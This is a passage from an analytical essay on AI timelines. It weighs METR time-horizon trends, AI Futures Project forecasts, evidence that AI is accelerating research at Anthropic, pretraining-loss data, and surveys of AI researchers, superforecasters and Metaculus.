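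A rough calculation shows that the assumed rate of algorithmic progress can shift the forecast by about a decade. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10²³ operations. If transformative AI needs the equivalent of 10³³, which is near the middle of Cotra's range, developers would reach it around 2044 at her rates of progress. If algorithms improve at the rate Ho and colleagues found and the other assumptions stay the same, developers would reach it around 2033. Sarma and colleagues found that by early 2026 most models based on computing power had central estimates in the 2030s, but complained that few independent researchers had tested these models.

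### The length of tasks AI can do

A forecaster can avoid comparisons with biology by measuring what AI systems do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert takes to finish it. It gives a model many tasks of different lengths, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the results. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve predicts a given success rate, usually 50%. A model with a 50% horizon of five hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that would take an expert five hours, however long the model takes.

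METR (2026) found that the longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, which is growth of a little more than threefold per year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January 2026 data, put recent growth higher, at about tenfold per year, or a doubling about every three and a half months. It attributed the faster growth to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and predicted a slowdown once such training took up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets.

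Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, found a similar acceleration on three other measures. "Reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, have been improving two to three times as fast as other models. But a fourth measure showed no acceleration.

The horizons have become hard to measure because the best models can now do most of the tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) reported a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra was by then working at METR, which had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the times for the rest.

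These errors affect the estimated horizons more than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out from the data that METR had used stronger experts for harder tasks, which might change the doubling time too.

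The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth was therefore less impressive than it looked. Outside the range from 2 to 30 minutes, increases by the same multiple were close to equally hard, so the finding is less of a problem for forecasts that start from today's longer horizons.

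### From a time horizon to a date

The AI Futures Project, the group that includes Kokotajlo, uses these measurements in its AI Futures Model. The model's main quantity is *effective compute*, the amount of computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A company can double its effective compute by buying twice as many chips or by finding a way to get the same results with half as many. The model simulates how effective compute grows, including any speedup from AI helping with research.

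The forecasters then have to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would take. In the original version of the model, they estimated how the time horizon grows with effective compute, chose the horizon that an Automated Coder would need, and calculated the effective compute required to reach it.

The required horizon is the weakest input. Suppose the 50% horizon was 12 hours in February 2026 and doubles every four months. One forecaster thinks an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. Another thinks it needs a hundred working years, or 200,000 hours, because a company's software is the work of many people over a long time. The first threshold is log₂(2,000/12) ≈ 7.4 doublings away, and the second is log₂(200,000/12) ≈ 14 doublings away.

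| Required horizon | Doublings | Date if each takes 4 months | Date if each takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working year | 7.4 | July 2028 | November 2027 |
| 100 working years | 14.0 | October 2030 | September 2028 |

They agree about every measurement but still differ by more than two years, or by almost four with the older doubling time of seven months. No experiment has shown which of them is right. If no finite horizon is enough to replace a company's engineers, the extrapolation gives no date.

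The last column assumes a *superexponential* trend, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. Both dates are earlier and the gap between them shrinks to about nine months, because at that pace even infinitely many doublings take only 40 months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls disagreement about whether the trend is superexponential, along with the required horizon, "huge weaknesses" of the method.

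In April 2026, Kokotajlo reduced the required horizon from three years to one, at an 80% success rate, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With his estimated doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months. AI Futures Project also cited faster growth in METR's measurements, and Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the doubling time from five and a half months to four.

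In August the group added two other ways to set the level. One uses company revenue, on the reasoning that customers pay more for AI that does more valuable work. Revenue growth has been speeding up. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026.

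The method the group prefers uses *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work because they have AI. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters extrapolate the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and a requirement of 20 for an Automated Coder. The time needed is

5 months × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months,

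which gives May 2028. The required level matters less here. The full model's median requirement is 32 instead of 20, and using that figure would add only three and a half months.

The present level of uplift is then the hard thing to estimate. A METR experiment measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. In an internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026, the average estimate was 4. If the true uplift in August was 1.2, the same formula gives May 2029, and if it was 1.04, it gives the spring of 2030. Anthropic's employees also reported a rise from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which is a doubling time of about two months before any correction. Kokotajlo used five months, partly in deference to other researchers.

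All three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because the same people chose the inputs for each method. The group's members still differed widely in their overall forecasts for the Automated Coder. The table includes forecasts from Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead, Kokotajlo's co-authors. The forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

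| Forecaster | Median in April 2026 | Median in August 2026 | 80% interval in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Halstead | not given | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |
| Lifland | mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |

### Anthropic's acceleration

Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps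 80% of the current acceleration.

Other ways of analysing the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the index covers mainly tasks with clear answers, so it may not reflect messier work.

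Outsiders can check little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Unreleased models matter a great deal to the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump in ability with no lasting change of pace. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

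A doubled pace implies that AI speeds up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Effective compute grows through better algorithms and through more training computation, and AI research assistants directly improve only the algorithms. To double the overall pace, algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms also takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each:

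rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × computation for experiments).

Without extra computation, making discoveries two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten because researchers have already used up the easier ideas. This matches informal polls in which Anthropic's staff reported that the latest internal models made them about twelve times as fast. She writes that if better AI keeps speeding up research, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

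### The November forecast

The AI Futures Project had not expected METR's figures, which its members took to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, the most bullish of them, Kokotajlo, had given an even chance of reaching that point before 2029. Their estimates of the chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks by the end of 2027 ranged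 from 35% to 65%.

They used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that employees report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the speed-up that each point on the capability index brings | July or December 2027 |
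| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because most of the methods rely on data from Anthropic, and several use its employees' reports or METR's estimate of the company's pace. The last method also discards at least 96% of its simulations, because it keeps only those that match what happened. That is a reasonable way to learn from a surprise, but it means the February 2027 date comes from a small, unusual set of simulations, produced by a model that had just failed an important test. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later. They had some ideas about why the model had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

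Even so, if the doubter gave the forecast a 5% chance of being based on a sound reading of the evidence, and took its figure to be 50%, it would add 2.5 percentage points to her probability that AI matches top experts by the end of 2027. That is more than the 2% probability she gives to transformative AI arriving in the whole decade to 2036.

### Evidence from pretraining

Later the same month, OpenAI's chief scientist published the *pretraining loss* of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). In *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict text, before it learns to solve problems and follow instructions through reinforcement learning. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Pachocki considers prediction the source of most of what AI systems can do and wants developers to use it as a common measure of progress.

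*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, analyses the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

This is striking because it comes from a different company and a different measure, but it doesn't show that AI caused the change. An analyst who posts as gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. In gw's account, when OpenAI solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once, along with computing power it had not yet been able to use. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, only that it is the explanation others must improve on. If it is right, the burst of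 progress will end when OpenAI has caught up.

Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capabilities while o3 scored 149, largely because o3 had more reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but stresses that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all.

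Since then, the opposite mismatch has appeared. OpenAI's loss has departed from its old trend, while two capability indices have stayed on theirs. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use a longer written answer. A model that predicts each word better may do only slightly better over a whole task. Until someone settles this, a sevenfold acceleration in loss improvement is poor evidence for a similar acceleration in what AI can do.

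### Would faster research lead to superintelligence?

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) explains why he became less comfortable with METR's findings after at first largely endorsing them. He mainly argues that METR studied the automation of AI research, while people with long timelines usually doubt a later step. They think that even a superhuman AI researcher would need data from fields outside AI, such as medicine or management, which takes time to collect. METR's report contains no evidence about this step, so it should not change the minds of people who doubt it.

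METR's own tests partly support this view. In November it published harder tests, some of which require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, and nobody knows how much those gains carry over to other work. But designing tests is part of AI research, so these results are also evidence against a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

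Tadepalli's other arguments concern how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR ruled out faster growth in the computation used for training models as a major cause, but not faster growth in the computation used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has every reason to give them more computation to test their ideas. In a follow-up, Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

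software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computation for experiments^0.45.

In this formula, a fourfold increase in labour makes software progress about 2.1 times as fast. If computation for experiments is also twice what the old trend would have provided, labour only has to increase about 2.3-fold to have the same effect. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50% after accounting for the extra computation.

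AI is arguably still the indirect cause if the company bought the computation because AI had made its researchers more productive. Even so, an acceleration that depends on chips is less likely to run away than one that depends on AI researchers, because a company can copy an AI researcher cheaply, while chips for experiments cost money and take time to build.

He also thinks the speed-ups that Anthropic's staff report are far too high. If AI really made researchers seven times as fast, the formula implies that Anthropic would rather lose 91% of its computation for experiments than give up its best models, since 7^0.55 equals about 10.8^0.45 and 1/10.8 is about 9%. He doubts the researchers would agree to that. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 30% of their team's computation to use leading models instead of the older GPT-5.2. The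 same reasoning implies that they work only about 1.3 times as fast with the leading models.

Asking people what they would give up is a better method than asking them for a multiple, because it makes them consider all their work and not just the times when AI helped most. But the two surveys don't measure quite the same thing. OpenAI's researchers compared new AI with GPT-5.2, which was already useful, so their answers understate how much they gain from AI altogether. They also work at a different company from the one METR studied. Tadepalli expects the true speed-up to be higher than the survey suggests, though not by much.

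His last piece of evidence is that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 models caught up with those of competitors that supposedly had much better AI to help them. He argues that if AI assistance were the main driver of progress, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind.

In September, before METR's report, the writer Ramez Naam made a more general argument against an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster and faster. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but argues that progress also gets harder, because each advance uses up easier ideas and the next one takes more researchers and computation. He estimates that the feedback from better AI to faster research would have to be five to ten times as strong as it is now just to sustain itself.

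A simple version of such a loop shows what this means. Suppose each unit of progress made by people improves AI enough to add a further g units. That addition improves AI again and adds g² units, and so on. If g is less than 1, the total is

1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g),

and the loop speeds up progress by a fixed factor. If g is 1 or more, progress has no such limit. Read this way, Naam's estimate puts g between 0.1 and 0.2, so AI would make progress only about 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast. The speed-up of 1.7 that the AI Futures Project derives from METR's report would put g at about 0.4. That is at least twice as strong as Naam thought, but still less than half of what a runaway process needs.

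The AI Futures Project can reply that the feedback will grow stronger as AI takes over more of the work. Naam's claim that there were no signs of acceleration looks weaker after November, and he had acknowledged that he might be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. His point about harder problems still holds, though it applies more to the speed of AI progress than to the arrival of superhuman AI. Noah Smith, who published the essay, expects AI to be superhuman in most or all respects by 2040 whether or not an intelligence explosion happens.

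### What evidence would separate the two sides

AI companies could settle much of the dispute by releasing figures they already have. Anthropic knows how fast its computation for experiments has grown. If that growth stayed on its old trend while progress doubled, Tadepalli's main explanation for the acceleration would be wrong. If the growth rose steeply, forecasts that attribute most of the acceleration to AI would need later dates. Anthropic could also ask its researchers, as OpenAI did with its own, how much computation they would trade for AI, and METR could compare the answers with the twelvefold speed-up they reported.

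If better AI is making research faster and faster, Anthropic's progress should rise well above twice its old rate during 2027, even without unusual growth in computation. A steady rate of about double would fit Naam's view better. If gw's explanation is right, OpenAI's pretraining loss will go back to falling more slowly once the company has used up its backlog of ideas and chips.

The dispute about superintelligence may stay open even if AI gets better at research, since sceptics such as Tadepalli can accept a superhuman AI researcher and still expect a long delay before superintelligence. Tests in fields where answers are hard to check are more relevant. If models soon design evaluations that METR's staff want to use, and improve at similar work outside AI as quickly as they have at coding, there will be less reason to expect such a delay. Sarma and colleagues suggest that a government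 should reconsider its assumptions about long timelines if AI independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, or substantially automates more than half of AI research.

The November forecast can also be tested directly by the end of 2027. If AI that surpasses top experts at virtually all tasks has arrived by then, the result will favour Lifland and colleagues over a sceptic who gave it a 1% chance by a factor of 35 to 65. If it hasn't, the result will favour the sceptic by a factor of only about 1.5 to 3. Neither factor applies if the companies deliberately slow down, because the forecast assumes that they won't.

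## What AI researchers and skilled forecasters say

The November forecast came from a handful of professional AI forecasters. Readers who want forecasts from more people can consult surveys of thousands of AI researchers, panels that include superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments), or websites that combine the guesses of interested amateurs. Most of these groups expect advanced AI later than the AI Futures Project does, and their forecasts differ from one another by decades.

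### The surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The figures people usually quote come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, which reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The 2023 round drew 2,778 replies from people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. The 2022 round covered two conferences and drew 738 replies.

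The survey's main question was when *high-level machine intelligence* would be feasible. It defined this as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that science would continue without a major disruption and to ignore whether anyone would choose to use the machines.

Each respondent gave three pairs of a probability and a year, for example 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's points and then averaged the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%. A second question was about the *full automation of labour*, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

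| Survey | 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance of the same | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | not given | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 13 years earlier in the next survey, little more than a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between those last two surveys. Adding four venues to the sample doesn't explain the larger shift, because researchers from those venues gave similar answers to those from the original two.

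Forecasts for specific tasks moved much less. Both rounds included 32 of the same tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. The expected date for these moved one year earlier on average, though for 11 of them it moved later. Some difference was inevitable, because a task that people expect within ten years can't come forward by thirteen. But researchers seem to have changed their minds more about the distant goal than about the steps toward it.

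An average curve may not match any respondent's opinion. If half the respondents gave a 90% chance by 2047 and the other half gave 10%, the average would be 50%. Respondents' actual answers ranged from the next few years to hundreds of years away, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. The early end of the curve is especially hard to interpret. An average of 10% by 2027 could mean that most researchers gave about 10%, or that one in ten gave 100% and the rest gave 0%.

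AI Impacts' reanalysis of the data, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, therefore recommends always showing the range of answers. It also tries using the median answer instead of the mean, which changes the result a good deal, but expresses very low confidence that this is an improvement. The mean has one advantage for decisions about risk, because someone who can't tell which researchers are right, and treats each as equally likely to be, should use the average of their probabilities.

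### Why "all tasks" and "all occupations" are 70 years apart

In 2023 the 50% date for machines being able to do every occupation was 69 years later than the date for every task, and the gap was more than sixty years in all three rounds that Grace and colleagues compare. The two dates should be nearly the same, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. AI Impacts assigns questions at random, so the gap can't come from asking one question of optimists and the other of sceptics.

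Sarma and colleagues argue that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. The survey's wording contradicts this, since both questions included an instruction to think of "feasibility, not adoption", though some respondents may have ignored it. 80,000 Hours suggests that people were imagining jobs such as the priesthood, which we might keep for humans whatever machines can do, but both questions also included an instruction to disregard such advantages of being human.

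Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they point out two differences in the questionnaire. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue undisrupted. And before answering about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one by one, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. This second difference could plausibly have a large effect, because someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work may find it harder to believe that machines will soon do everything than someone asked about "every task" in the abstract.

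The form of the answer also affects the forecasts. Half of the respondents received fixed probabilities and supplied the years. The other half received fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and supplied the probabilities. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years (by 2040) and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34 years (by 2057), although the content of the question was identical.

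80,000 Hours reports that the median researcher gave AI a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's work by 2033, and 10% by 2043. Yet the average curve for high-level machine intelligence reaches 25% at about 2032. Machines that can do every task can do AI research, so the chance of automating AI research should be at least as high. Comparing a median with a mean accounts for some of the mismatch. The low figures also probably come from the respondents who were asked for probabilities at fixed years, since 2033 and 2043 are ten and twenty years after the survey. That group gave later forecasts throughout.

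Grace and colleagues estimated a date in a third way, by asking researchers how far their own area had come towards human-level performance during their time in it and extending that pace into the future. The median area would get there in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years for all tasks and far from the 93 for all occupations. This isn't strong support for the earlier date, because machines can't do everything until the slowest areas reach human level, and the median doesn't show how long those areas will take.

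Nobody has shown which wording captures what researchers expect, and they may not have had a settled expectation before being asked. The reanalysis favours combining the two questions, with moderate confidence. Weighting them equally gives a little more than 30% for 2047, the average of 50% from one question and more than 10% from the other.

The survey also bears on Chappell's claim that superintelligence has at least a 1% chance of arriving within a decade. Respondents considered how likely it was that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and the median answer was 10%. Multiplying that by the 25% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2032 gives

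25% × 10% = 2.5%

for superintelligence by about 2034. Using the later wording, with its 10% chance of full automation by 2037, gives 1% by about 2039. These are rough figures, since they multiply an average from one question by a median from another. Even so, a chance of about 1% seems to follow from fairly ordinary opinions among AI researchers in 2023.

### Who answered

About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* warned that the survey may have leaned towards an alarmist view, which could happen, for example, if worried researchers were more likely to reply.

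AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods responds that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and that the group paid respondents (it mentions $50 each). It adds that 95% of those who answered any question reached the last page. Only about 10% said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. A similar survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 4%. AI Impacts did find some bias. People with first degrees from Asia replied less often than average and expected high-level machine intelligence sooner, so correcting for this would make the forecast date slightly earlier.

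In a discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano tried to estimate how much selective replies could skew the results. About 40% of respondents had given an outcome as bad as extinction at least a 10% chance. If worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as others, the true share would be about 20%, which is still a large minority.

In the worst case for arrival dates, every researcher who didn't reply would have given high-level machine intelligence no chance of arriving by 2032. The average over everyone contacted would then be 15% of 25%, or about 3.8%. The same assumption gives a 1.5% chance of full automation of labour by 2037. The assumption is absurd, but the calculation shows that missing replies alone can't bring the researchers' average down to a small fraction of 1%. A sceptic needs a different objection, for example that publishing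 papers on AI doesn't make anyone good at predicting its future. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI and not in forecasting.

Other surveys of researchers have asked questions that don't yield dates. In one covered by Tech Brew (2025), 51% called AGI inevitable and 24% disagreed. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on another in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. People can favour that policy because they expect powerful AI soon or because they dislike the AI they already have.

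### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of the eighth round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

The panel defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. (A footnote to the results describes a stricter test, beating *top* human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.) This definition doesn't require robots, so it is easier to meet than the one in the AI Impacts survey.

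The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. Assuming that it would, the experts' median date for its arrival was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The institute's heading gives a median forecast of AGI by 2050, which is easy to misread as an even chance overall. The conditional probabilities have to be multiplied by 80% to get the overall ones, which makes the chance of AGI by 2050 about 40%.

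| By | Chance if AGI exists before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which is halfway between the 2050 and 2065 figures, so the overall median is about 2057. Superforecasters also gave 80% but had a conditional median of 2047, so their overall chance by 2047 is 40%. Multiplying the medians gives only an approximation, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other.

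These are forecasts of when more than half of the panel will vote that AGI exists. Experts were already arguing in early 2026 about whether it did, so a majority could take years to form after some members are convinced. The requirement that AGI be commercially available also delays the date. A company could build such a system, keep it for its own use and become powerful while the panel still correctly voted no.

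Another question in the same wave comes closer to transformative AI. It used the statistician Nate Silver's "Technological Richter Scale", on which electricity is an 8 (the "technology of the century"), agriculture is a 9, and the rise of humans is a 10. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that AI's impact would be a 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance that it would be a 10, for a combined 35% chance of an impact at least as large as agriculture's. Superforecasters put the combined chance at 31.5%.

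Both figures are well above the 20% chance of AGI by 2039, although the two questions cover almost the same period. The answers could be consistent because, as Karnofsky argued, AI could transform the world without matching people at everything, and the panel's definition of AGI also requires a majority vote. Another reason may be that the 35% is a mean, which a few very confident people can raise, while the 20% comes from medians. But people may instead give higher probabilities when shown a vivid scale with named levels than when given a demanding definition, much as they gave earlier dates for "every task" than for "every occupation".

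Superforecasters had changed their forecasts more than experts since the first wave in the summer of 2025. Their average expected level for 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89, while the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030. Both groups thought that at the end of 2026 the longest software tasks AI could complete at that success rate would be about three and a half hours long, and METR measured a length of 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey had closed.

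### A disputed question

The panel's first wave, in 2025, described three scenarios for the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%. Readers raised two objections.

They first objected that people who expected much less progress than the "slow" scenario had no scenario to choose. In that scenario, AI can already do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots make coffee and load dishwashers. A co-author of the institute's report, replying in a personal capacity, pointed out that the question asked which scenario would match best, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and added that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened. The reply is logically fair,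 but calling so much progress "slow" may still lead people to treat it as the least they should expect.

The other objection was that the institute had reported the answers as probabilities, although the question had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. A forecaster who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of her colleagues to call it rapid, would have answered 25% for the rapid scenario while giving it no chance of being the majority's choice. The institute accepted the objection and corrected its report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

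The AGI question in the eighth wave avoids this mistake because it asks for the probability that the vote will pass 50%, and the institute reports a probability.

### Forecasting platforms

Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to contribute, has drawn nearly two thousand responses to its long-running question on AGI. 80,000 Hours reports that in February 2026 the combined forecast was a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. In 2020, the median forecast was fifty years away, but over the year to February 2026 the 25% and 50% dates both moved two years later.

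The question requires a single system to pass a long Turing test, assemble a complicated model car, do well on exam questions across many subjects, and solve programming problems. 80,000 Hours criticises this definition as both too strict and too loose. A system might do most office work and much of science but fail because robotics lags behind. Another might pass all four tests but be unable to carry out a long project or have an original scientific idea, in which case its arrival might change little.

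Other forecasters have used the same definition, so their forecasts can be compared directly. In 2022, a group of 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance by about 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety, a team of especially successful forecasters who had studied AI closely, gave about 28% by 2030. ChatGPT's release between the two forecasts probably doesn't explain the whole eighteen-year difference, because Samotsvety's members were already more interested in AI. Their interest may have led them to learn more about AI, but they may also have become interested because they already expected it to matter. The comparison can't separate these two effects.

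### What each group knows, and what it has to gain

AI company leaders see unreleased systems, and they give the earliest dates. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicting AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Company leaders raise money on the strength of their predictions, and few would run an AI company if they thought the technology was a century away. 80,000 Hours still gives their views some weight because, although too optimistic, they have been among the most accurate about recent progress.

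Their staff have a different mix of motives. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that the companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". The signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing such research. A wish to attract investors doesn't explain that request well. But the signatories are a self-selected group, and the statement gives neither a date nor a probability, so it can't be used as an estimate of when transformative AI will arrive.

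Researchers' views also vary with where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but those in universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. A sample of 25 can't show whether this is because company researchers know more about the newest systems, joined because they already expected a great deal from AI, or have come to share their colleagues' expectations.

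Superforecasters have the least to gain from any particular answer and the best record on short-run political questions. But many of them know less about AI, and their success at predicting events a few months away may not carry over to an unprecedented event decades away. A better test would be how well each group has predicted AI progress. In one such comparison, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people with short timelines did about as well as people with long ones.

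The general movement towards earlier dates appears across different forecasting methods. Sarma and colleagues think this makes it a stronger signal because the methods are independent. They are less independent than that suggests, because members of every group saw ChatGPT and read one another's forecasts, and some belong to more than one group. Eli Lifland, for example, helps lead Samotsvety and co-wrote the AI Futures Project's forecasts. The agreement is still some evidence, since it shows that many kinds of people found the same events surprising, but it is weaker evidence than several separate discoveries would be.

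### Set against the threshold

These figures can replace the doubter's invented 2% in the earlier example of a $10 billion safety programme. Assuming a conditional risk of 5%, the last column of the table shows how much of the risk the programme would have to remove to be worth its cost.

| Forecast | Arrival credence | Share of the risk the programme must remove |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, AGI (2026) | 50% by 2033 | 0.012% |
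| AI researchers, all tasks (2023) | 25% by about 2032 | 0.024% |
| Expert panel, AGI by majority vote (2026) | 20% by 2039 | 0.03% |
| AI researchers, all occupations (2023) | 10% by 2037 | 0.06% |
| Median AI researcher, AI research alone (2023) | 5% by 2033 | 0.12% |
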